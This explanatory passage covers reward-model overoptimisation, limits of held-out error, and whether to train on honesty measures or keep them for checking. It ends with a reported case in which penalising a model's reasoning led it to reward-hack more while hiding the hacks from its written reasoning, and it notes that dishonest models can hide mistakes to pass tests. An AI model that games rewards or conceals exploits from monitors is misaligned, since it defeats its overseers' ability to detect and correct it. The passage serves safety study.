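Suppose r is 0.8, the common type of reply has a proxy reward one standard deviation above average, and all other replies are one standard deviation below. The first change then raises the proxy reward by 0.8, and the true reward must rise by at least 0.4. For the second change, suppose the exploit's proxy reward is 20 standard deviations above average. The proxy reward rises by 2, but the square root in the formula is about 6, so the true reward could fall by as much as 5. A penalty based on KL divergence would penalise the two changes by roughly similar amounts.

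The chi-squared penalty penalises rare outputs heavily because a correlation measured on the reference policy's behaviour contains almost no information about them. Unlike the angle θ, this correlation can be estimated by asking people to rate a sample of the reference policy's outputs. However, the penalty is just as heavy for an excellent answer that the reference policy almost never gives. The penalty therefore suits a designer who wants to refine what a model already does, but it makes large improvements on hard problems difficult.

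### Low error and a poor policy

Before training on a reward model, developers usually check how well it predicts comparisons left out of its training data. Fluri and colleagues show that a low error on these comparisons doesn't ensure a good policy, again because optimisation can concentrate on outputs that are rare in the data.

For example, a reward model might score every reply correctly except one exploit, which it scores 1 instead of 0. If the exploit makes up one in 10,000 of the replies in the data, the average error is 0.0001, and a test on a few thousand replies would probably miss it. But if the best honest reply has a reward of 0.9, a policy that maximises the learned reward will always choose the exploit and earn a true reward of 0 instead of 0.9.

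A low average error limits how much worse the chosen policy can be than the best one, provided every output appears often enough in the data. If each output makes up at least a share m of the data and the average error is ε, no single error can exceed ε/m, so the chosen policy is at most 2ε/m worse than the best one. With 100 equally common outputs and an average error of 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.02. This limit is useless for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 fragments, so almost all of them must make up a negligible share of any dataset.

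Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out data withstand optimisation about equally well, whether they reached that error through model size or more training data. This may be because reward models from one family, trained on similar data, tend to make similar mistakes, so their held-out error indicates how many mistakes remain. A developer comparing reward models from different families has less reason to trust held-out error. Measures such as harm-aware accuracy are based on errors on the language model's own outputs, which helps at the start of training, but those outputs change as training continues.

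### Training on a measure or keeping it for checking

Every method of finding the turning point needs evidence about the true reward that doesn't come from the proxy. A developer with several imperfect measures of honesty, for example, therefore has to decide which to train on and which to keep for checking the result. Training on a measure may make models more honest, but it also makes dishonest models more likely to pass it, so the measure becomes less useful as a test.

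Bayes' rule shows how these effects combine:

odds of honesty after passing = odds before the test × (honest models' pass rate / dishonest models' pass rate)

Suppose half of all training runs produce an honest model, and a test passes 90 per cent of honest models and 30 per cent of dishonest ones. Passing the test raises the odds that a model is honest from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1. The table compares this with two cases in which the developer trains on the test until every model passes.

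| Use of the test | Honest models before the test | Honest models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Kept for checking | 50% | 75% |
| Trained on, with a large effect on honesty | 80% | 80% |
| Trained on, with a small effect on honesty | 60% | 60% |

Whether it is better to train on the test depends on the case. In the second row, training on it is better, even though the test no longer detects anything. In the third row, training on it is worse, because it makes some models honest but removes the means of finding the models that are still dishonest.

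If dishonest models pass a test more often than honest ones, selecting the models that pass lowers the share of honest models. This may happen when a developer rewards models for confessing few mistakes, because a fairly honest model will admit its mistakes and a dishonest one can hide them.

Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake a good result, so a measure might shape its behaviour in the intended way, but a more capable model can learn to score well without otherwise changing its behaviour. This is an argument for training on some measures early and keeping others for the end, though it assumes that good habits learned early survive later training.

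Using a test only to check models, and not to train them, makes development more expensive because the developer must discard the models that fail. If only one run in ten passes, getting a passing model takes ten runs on average, which few developers could afford for their largest models. The runs also usually share the same methods and much of the same data, so their results aren't independent. After several failures, a developer should suspect the method and change it instead of running it again until a model happens to pass. The developer can compare training methods on small, cheap runs before starting an expensive one.

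Choosing among finished models by their scores on a held-out test also optimises against that test, though much more weakly than training does. If the test's random error varies as much between models as honesty does, on average only half of the winner's lead reflects a real difference in honesty. The lead becomes less reliable as a developer compares more models that were adjusted to do well on the test.

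### Google's accidental penalty

Developers often reserve a model's written reasoning for checking, because a model about to exploit a flaw in its task often writes that it will. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened in a small training run, not part of any production model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well as the answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results.

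| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2 to 36.4% |

The model's solutions suggest that it was exploiting its tasks more often while writing about it less, though a developer who counted the terms would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent as the features associated with them, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled. Training on this measure made it weaker evidence of whether the model was hacking, and brought no visible improvement in behaviour.

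Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But the evidence comes from one small run that nobody designed as an experiment, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and penalties.

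Even with the penalty, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks in its reasoning at the end of the run, so a reader would have caught most of them. But because the share it mentioned had changed during training, a count of mentions could no longer show whether hacking was becoming more or less common.
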